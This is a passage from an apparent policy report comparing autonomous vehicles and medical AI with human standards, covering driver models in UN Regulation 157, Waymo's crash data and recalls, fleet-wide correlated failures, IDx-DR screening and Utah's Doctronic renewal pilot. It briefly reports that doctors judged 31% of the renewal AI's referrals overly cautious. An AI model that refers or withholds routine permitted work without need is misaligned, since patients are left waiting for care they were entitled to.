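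RoSPA would set a standard above careful and competent driving, including "predictably safe performance" across times, places and scenarios. That would cover how errors are spread over conditions as well as over victims, but RoSPA didn't propose a way to measure such performance.

The call for evidence described two ways of comparing self-driving vehicles with human drivers. One uses aggregate data on typical drivers. The other models how careful and competent drivers would perform and compares the vehicle with that model in each scenario. This avoids sorting real drivers into careful and careless ones.

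### A careful driver as a calculation

International rules already use such a model. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads and can ask the driver to take over. The regulation originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h and now applies up to 130 km/h. While active, a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

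According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the regulation provides two driver models for deciding which collisions are preventable in three types of motorway event. If the model driver could have avoided the crash, the system must avoid it too.

A simple model of this kind needs only a reaction time and a braking rate. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, when another car pulls in front of it at a steady 20. The first car is closing the gap at 10 metres per second. To avoid a crash, it needs a gap of at least

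vt + v²/2a,

where v is the difference in speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. With illustrative values of one second and 5 metres per second squared, which are not the regulation's own, the gap shrinks by 10 metres before the driver brakes and by another 10 during braking. The crash is therefore preventable if the other car pulls in more than 20 metres ahead. At 25 metres the system would have to avoid it, and at 15 metres a crash would be excusable.

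The result depends on when the model driver could first have noticed the danger. When another car cuts in, the 2021 text (reproduced by the legal database Lexploria) therefore requires the system to avoid a collision only if, among other conditions, that car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Where the text gives no specific rule, the system must reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

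This approach comes closer than Principle 5 to a standard for where errors may occur. It defines in advance the situations in which a crash is acceptable, and anyone with the formula can check whether a situation is one of them. A system that met the standard perfectly would crash only where the model driver would also have crashed.

However, the formula sets a requirement and cannot predict whether a system will meet it. Engineers can test only some combinations of speed and distance, and a system that passes them all might still fail at a combination in between. It might also brake in time for every ordinary car but fail to detect an unusual trailer. The formula also assumes a fixed reaction time for the careful driver, but real drivers react at different speeds and some would crash at 21 metres. It covers only three types of motorway event, which are a small part of driving. City streets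 also have pedestrians, cyclists, buses and roadworks, often all at once.

### New rules in 2026

A much broader UN regulation followed a week after the British draft. A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* gives the regulation's number as 185. The regulation covers cars, buses and goods vehicles. More than half of the 62 parties to the main international agreement on vehicle approval voted, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working group responsible, expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

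The draft regulation quoted in the British consultation requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". In 2025 the department expected the regulation to leave this concept undefined to allow some flexibility, and to add more specific requirements for behaviour and outcomes.

Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and monitor their vehicles once they are in use. Because a manufacturer has to identify the risks in each environment before the vehicles go on sale, a safety case could give a regulator advance information that Principle 5 doesn't. Some respondents to the British call for evidence, mostly from industry, suggested that monitoring should focus on whether the claims in the safety case had been right, which would test the manufacturer's forecasts. For example,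 a company that had listed heavy rain and temporary road signs as its main risks would have to explain a series of crashes on clear days.

The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The next day, the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), in which it supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation". The London Assembly committee's less favourable report followed in October. It concerns a separate permit for driverless passenger services, which the government can grant in London only if Transport for London consents. Companies were testing vehicles in London and aimed to carry passengers before the end of the year.

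The department plans to publish a summary of the responses and then lay a draft statement before Parliament. It expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027. Parliament has to approve the statement before any vehicle can be authorised under the Act, so the wording of Principle 5 could still change.

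## Waymo: fewer crashes, and failures repeated across a fleet

Waymo, whose American record the British government cites, is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

Waymo regularly updates a web page that compares its cars' crashes with human drivers'. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of average drivers under Waymo's human benchmark. Their rate of crashes with any injury was 82% lower, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for the benchmark.

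The benchmark starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense parts of a city. It also corrects for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by nearly half. Waymo makes this correction for crashes with any injury, but not for its counts of serious injuries and airbag deployments.

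The result compares Waymo with average human driving, not with the careful and competent driving that British law requires. Waymo says it can't easily build a benchmark of unimpaired drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

### An independent count

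Companies report far more of their crashes than people do. Until June 2025, federal rules made them report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park. Waymo adjusts for this by raising the human crash figure. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead lowered the companies' figure in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

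The researchers collected company reports of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

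| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only 0.56 million miles there, over which human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes. Waymo's two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, against a benchmark of 3.25.

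Waymo's cars crashed more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, while human drivers crashed less often there. A forecast of the gap between Waymo and human drivers in San Francisco based on the Phoenix results would have been badly wrong. This may be partly because the human figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues count 1.33 human injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix. Dividing by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes gives 1.96, close to Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. The two also agree closely in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, the same calculation gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The periods differ, but most of the gap probably comes from Waymo's focus on the densest streets. Waymo's benchmark may well be the fairer comparison, but against 1.87, its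 injury crash rate in San Francisco would be 64% lower instead of 90% lower.

The weakest part of the IIHS method is judging what a reasonable person would report, because the companies write the incident descriptions and often remove details. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar test, and it classed 26.8% of incidents as reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, still 61% below the human rate.

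Injury comparisons need an extra adjustment because an empty car has no occupants to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% below the benchmark.

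IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the current data system would be inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

### The crashes that remain

Waymo's cars also crash in different ways from human drivers. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Injury crashes involving cyclists, motorcyclists, pedestrians or a single vehicle were also significantly less common, as were secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision. No type was significantly more common than among human drivers.

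Waymo's page now has nearly five times as many miles:

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

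Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the benchmark's. This makes the type of Waymo's next injury crash fairly easy to guess, though not its time or place.

It can take a long time to find out whether one group is worse off, as it has with cyclists. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher. A regulator applying the British draft's rule against disproportionate risk to any group could not have concluded anything from that result. Waymo's later count, which covers only injury crashes, is much more reassuring.

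Jang studied only what type a crash is likely to be, given that one has happened. This doesn't require mileage data, so the analysis could include companies that publish none. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes.

Some patterns may be harder for people to guess. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In matched conditions, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. The study covered several companies and included driver-assistance systems, so the result may not apply to Waymo today.

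### Being hit from behind

Waymo's figures don't show its cars being hit from behind more often than other cars, as we would expect if other drivers couldn't anticipate them. Waymo's front-to-rear crashes are 48% below the benchmark. Every front-to-rear crash between two cars has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so Waymo's crashes of this type would be about 50% below the benchmark if its cars never ran into the car ahead and other drivers ran into them as often as they run into anyone else.

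Teoh and colleagues separated crashes in which a Waymo car hit the car ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. Waymo's cars hit the car ahead twice in 50 million miles, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers hit them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. In Jang's data from all companies, driverless cars hit the car ahead about once for every eight times that another car hit them from behind.

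Judging by crashes, other drivers seem to anticipate Waymo's cars at least about as well as they anticipate cars driven by people. Crashes are a crude measure, because a driver startled by a sudden stop usually brakes in time. They also can't separate the cars' behaviour from that of the drivers behind them, who may leave more room for a car they can see is a robotaxi.

Abrupt braking could still cause some of these crashes. Jang checked for this by comparing how often driverless and human-driven cars were stationary when hit from behind. The figures were 52% for driverless cars and 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang found no sign that the driverless cars' driving style was making other vehicles more likely to hit them. But a car hit while braking hard is still moving, so this comparison could miss crashes caused by abrupt braking. Data on how hard each car braked just before it was hit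 would be a better test.

Individual crash reports give a similar picture. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* examined 38 crashes from July 2024 to February 2025 that had caused an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. One was clearly Waymo's fault, and 34 seemed mostly or entirely the fault of others. An earlier Understanding AI review, *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, acknowledged that erratic braking might have contributed to a few rear-end crashes. Blame is a poor guide to predictability, because a driver who follows too closely may be at fault for hitting a car even if it stopped unexpectedly and for no visible reason.

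### A driver who never looks away

To judge individual events, Waymo uses the always-attentive simulated driver from its collision-avoidance tests. It calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". According to Kusano and colleagues, the model's response times come from a paper by Engström and colleagues, who fitted a straight line to data on people who were looking at the road when a conflict arose:

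response time = a + b × ramp-up time,

where ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become clear. A child who runs out from behind a van gives a short ramp-up, and a car that drifts slowly out of its lane gives a long one. Raising or lowering a makes the model driver slower or quicker, much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Whoever sets a therefore decides how strict the comparison is.

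Waymo applied the model publicly after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed quickly from behind a large Chevrolet into the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car, which was empty, was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

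According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, but a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

But the comparison begins when the child appears, and it seems to give the model driver the same speed as the Waymo car. NHTSA (2026) noted that the crash happened during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver who had already slowed to 10 mph because of these conditions would have hit her at 10 mph or less, even without braking. The model measures how well a driver reacts to a surprise but not how well the driver anticipated it, and people in the British workshops considered anticipation a mark of good driving. In March 2026 the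 NTSB was still investigating the cause.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. Human driving in America causes roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have an e^(−0.012m) chance of driving m million miles without a death, which falls to 5% at about 250 million miles. A fleet therefore has to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If it has one death, it has to drive about 395 million miles.

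The number of miles needed without a fatal crash depends on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. The rate is higher partly because it counts every driver involved, so a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

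These calculations also assume that the same driver covers every mile. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Simulation can provide some of the missing evidence. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation tests only the situations engineers put into it, and some of the fleet's most publicised failures came from situations they had not foreseen.

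### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after stopping or slowing down.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the cause was an interaction between a software release and an existing feature that kept the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release, dated 20 August, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car moved off. The release had reached most of the fleet by mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September.

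Nobody could have learned of this fault from the cars' earlier record, however long, because the old feature had never caused this behaviour. People's habits are more stable. A driver who has stopped for school buses for ten years is unlikely to start driving past them overnight, and it would be very strange if 3,000 drivers did so in the same month.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. In its formal recall in December, Waymo reported that all 3,067 vehicles covered had the defect.

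The Austin school district had by then documented 19 incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them happened after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software. Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain a further citation on 1 December. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused, a district spokesperson told Community Impact (2025). The district could propose such a narrow restriction because, once people knew of the fault, they could predict fairly well when and where it would appear.

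Waymo carried on because of its cars' average performance. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made them better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, because people often pass stopped school buses illegally too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update, in which six vehicles passed a stopped bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

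The sixth was a Waymo car, which had been the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A parent at the kerb would have seen the same failure as in the autumn, but it had a different cause. An engineer who knew that Waymo had removed the software fault might have expected the car to wait, and would have been more surprised than a parent who knew only that Waymo's cars sometimes pass school buses.

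On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was examining came after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited, but eight months without a citation suggests at least some improvement.

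Shared software also has the advantage that a single incident can lead to a restriction on every car, whereas no authority could change the habits of thousands of human drivers in a day. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo barred its whole fleet that same day from faster roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In another recall, NHTSA warned that cars might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, and Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

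### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, but it was unclear how many were on the road.

The cars' software treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law.

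Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five, so no car waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting. Each car is behaving as it does on a normal day, so tests of one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem.

The stalled cars then blocked each other. Stanford CIS points out that such a jam is hard to clear with a system that treats each car as independent, because some cars have to move before others can. Waymo had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then announced a fleet-wide update to give the cars more information about power cuts, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported.

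None of this would count against Waymo in a comparison of injury crashes unless someone was hurt. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that a similar jam could form in an earthquake, flood or fire, when stalled cars would do far more harm.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 fails on one day in 1,000. The fleet averages one failure a day whether the cars fail independently or a single shared fault stops them all on the same day.

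The variance is 1,000 times higher for a fully shared fault than for independent failures. With n cars and a failure probability of p, it is np(1 − p) for independent failures, or 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.999. For a fully shared fault, it is n²p(1 − p), or 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 999.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.999 | 999 |
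| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a whole year with no failures | practically zero | 69% |

A regulator who watched the independent fleet for a year would see about 365 failures and could forecast the next year's total well. With the shared fault, the regulator would probably see no failures all year and would learn almost nothing about the day when all 1,000 cars stop.

A test of forecastability that scores cases one at a time would also rate the two fleets as equally predictable, because someone who gives each car a 0.1% chance of failing today has an expected Brier score of 0.000999 per car in both. To distinguish the fleets, the test would have to score forecasts of the total number of failures as well, or of the chance that many cars fail on the same day.

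Real fleets fall between these extremes. If the failures of any two cars have a correlation of ρ, the variance is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the variance from about 1 to about 11. Human drivers' failures are correlated too, since ice or fog can cause many of them on the same morning, but human drivers don't all pick up the same new habit overnight.

Every car had the school-bus fault, but it showed only when a car met a stopped bus in certain circumstances, so the 12 citations were spread over seven weeks. In the power cut, the cars shared the trigger as well as the software and the remote staff, so many of them failed within hours. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs to know how many cars have a fault, what triggers it, and how many cars could meet that trigger at once.

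A shared fault does become easier to forecast after it first appears. With a fully shared fault, an operator who sees one car fail in the morning can infer that the other 999 will fail too, whereas in the independent fleet one failure gives no information about the rest. The operator can therefore look for shared faults by releasing new software to a few cars first. If each tenth of the fleet ran a different version, and faults in different versions were independent, the variance would fall from 999 to about 100. Different versions would have helped much less in San Francisco, where all the cars relied on the same remote staff.

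## Medical AI that acts without a doctor: eye screening and prescription renewals

The first AI system that American regulators allowed to make a diagnosis on its own was not updated during its trial, whereas a single update can change how thousands of Waymo's cars drive. The system, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018 after comparing its performance with thresholds set in advance. In 2026 Utah began testing an AI system that renews prescriptions. The state judges it mainly by how often doctors agree with it.

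### Thresholds fixed in advance

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Within seconds, the system reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy and so needed to see a specialist.

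Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A test that flags everybody has 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity, so a standard has to cover both.

| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

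The system beat both targets, but its true sensitivity could still be below 85%, because the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. The trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5% to succeed.

Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The system flagged 173 of them, missed 25, and wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621 patients. The misses were mostly in milder cases. It missed one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 24 of the remaining 160.

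A clinic can also use the result to judge how likely an error is. About 27% of the "detected" results were wrong, compared with 4% of the "not detected" results. Every flagged patient goes to a specialist, who can correct the false alarms, which make up 65 of the 90 errors. The other 25 errors are among the 581 patients who were told they don't need a referral, and the result doesn't show which ones.

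The system also gave no result for 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease, because their photographs were too poor. These failures are much less dangerous than the 25 misses, because the clinic knows about them at once and can send the patient to a specialist.

### Why doctors did not set the standard

The trial compared the system's results with those of a specialist centre in Wisconsin that grades retinal images for drug trials. Certified photographers took a second set of pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the first and showed depth. Three experienced readers assessed them, and the majority decided the grade. The centre also used scans that measure the thickness of the retina.

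Practising ophthalmologists would have been a much easier standard to beat. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same grading scale. At those rates, they would have missed between 53 and 133 of the trial's 198 cases. A rule requiring the AI only to match them could have allowed more than twice, and perhaps five times, as many misses as the system made. The comparison is rough because the earlier studies had different patients, and doctors who miss more disease may also raise fewer false alarms.

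The standard is lower still if the baseline is the care patients actually receive. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. If half attend and their ophthalmologists detect 73% of cases, examinations find only about 37% of all cases. Using this baseline resembles the second aim in British law on self-driving vehicles, that roads should be safer with them than without them. An imperfect test in a family doctor's office could easily meet the equivalent standard for eye screening.

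The trial shows how many cases the system misses and, to some extent, which kind. But nobody measured whether ophthalmologists' misses would have been easier to predict, so neither these comparisons nor the FDA's decision shows whether the system is more or less predictable than the doctors.

### A locked algorithm in a new setting

Before the trial, an outside contractor locked the software and barred IDx from accessing it. A locked algorithm gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so all its error on that image is bias. This is an advantage over people, who may grade the same photograph differently from one day to the next. Locking the software doesn't guarantee the same answer for the same patient, though, because no two photographs are identical. About 35% of patients in the trial needed at least one retake before the pictures were good enough.

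Consistency also didn't make the error rate easy to predict in a new setting. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. At that rate, the system would have missed about six of the 198 cases, but it missed 25. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected some decline, and attribute it to less skilled photographers, a more typical mix of patients and a stricter reference standard. Because of the stricter standard, some of the extra misses were probably not new errors. The laboratory readers had graded the same flat images as the software, so they could not have seen some of the swelling that the Wisconsin centre found.

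The software raised more false alarms in patients under 65, probably because younger people's retinas often have a shiny surface that it can mistake for signs of disease. The trial found no significant effect of race, sex or clinic, but there were only 25 misses, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

Evidence from ordinary use mostly covers how many people get tested. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a review of the field, cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. It also notes that removing the clinician removes any continual feedback. A clinic that sends home everyone with a negative result won't find out which results were wrong until a later examination, or until a patient's sight gets worse. Testing more patients therefore doesn't, by itself, make the test's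 misses easier to forecast.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah took a different approach with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video appointments with doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, suspends certain state rules for 12 months so that the company's AI can renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership* (2026).

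A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, and renews the prescription or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. Originally, it could renew about 190 medicines.

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, doctors check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The benchmarks include how closely the AI's decisions match doctors' decisions, but the agreement sets no minimum, whereas IDx had numerical targets before its trial began.

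At the launch, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure came from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video appointments, not from renewals. In the same study, the system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases.

The results for renewals were lower. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of its referrals overly cautious. If that share applies to every referral, 1,000 requests would divide as follows:

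| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not yet renew |
|---|---|---|
| AI renews | 655 | 65 |
| AI refers to a doctor | 87 | 193 |

Overall, doctors agreed with about 85% of the system's decisions. If the reviewing doctor is always right, the system flagged 193 of the 258 requests that needed more attention, a sensitivity of 75%, and its specificity was 88%.

Doctronic also reports that at least one doctor approved the renewal in 97% of cases. When the first doctor wanted more information before approving, a second doctor reviewed the case. This rule favours the AI, because only objections get a second review. If half of doctors would approve a renewal, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two will. Using the 97% figure would raise the system's sensitivity from 75% to 90% without changing any of its decisions.

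### What agreement with doctors measures

Agreement is weak evidence that a decision is correct, because the doctor and the AI can make the same mistake. The reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. The state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what may be missing from that information, including recent blood tests, hospital discharge notes and diagnoses that the patient doesn't mention. Suppose a hospital stops a patient's blood-pressure tablets because they are harming the kidneys, and the patient forgets to say so. The pharmacy record still shows an active prescription, so the AI renews it, the reviewing doctor agrees, and the case counts as a success.

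Disagreement with a doctor doesn't prove that the AI is wrong. Experts reviewed the urgent-care cases in which Doctronic's diagnosis differed from the doctor's and preferred Doctronic's in 36% of them. The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. Tracking whether patients come to harm would be a better test of correctness, but it would require many more patients because serious harm from routine renewals is presumably rare.

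Agreement comes closer to measuring how predictable the AI's decisions are. A doctor could forecast each decision by assuming the AI will do what the doctor would do. Based on the figures in the table, that forecast would be right 85% of the time, compared with 72% for always predicting a renewal. State officials wrote in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a doctor could predict the AI's decisions about as well as a colleague's, which is the standard that a forecastability requirement would set for single actions.

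The evidence for this is thin. The slides give no figures, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. A fairer test would have doctors write down their own decision before seeing the AI's.

Even a fair test wouldn't show which renewals are mistakes. A 91% agreement rate could reflect frequent errors with blood thinners, which a pharmacist could watch for, or occasional errors with every medicine. The original 250-patient rule was unlikely to distinguish between these patterns, because it allowed little more than one patient per medicine on average.

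The state has since changed that rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. This should make it much easier to notice a problem with one type of medicine, but 250 is still a small sample for detecting rare harms. If doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

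In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but not to move to the later ones.

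In its May memorandum, the state proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding screening questions and regular doctor's visits for people on blood thinners. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. The state decided in the memorandum against requiring access to full medical records, partly because many human prescribers don't have them. Pharmacists can issue emergency refills from dispensing records, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve requests with little individual review. But the memorandum gives no error rate for any of these people, so its human baseline covers the information they have but not their results. The state also acknowledges that a patient's full history matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers.

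About three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so those results describe an AI working under a doctor's supervision. The initial term was due to end in October 2026, and the pilot could continue after that only if the office decided to extend it. That month Utah approved three more medical pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots*).

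### When the software changes

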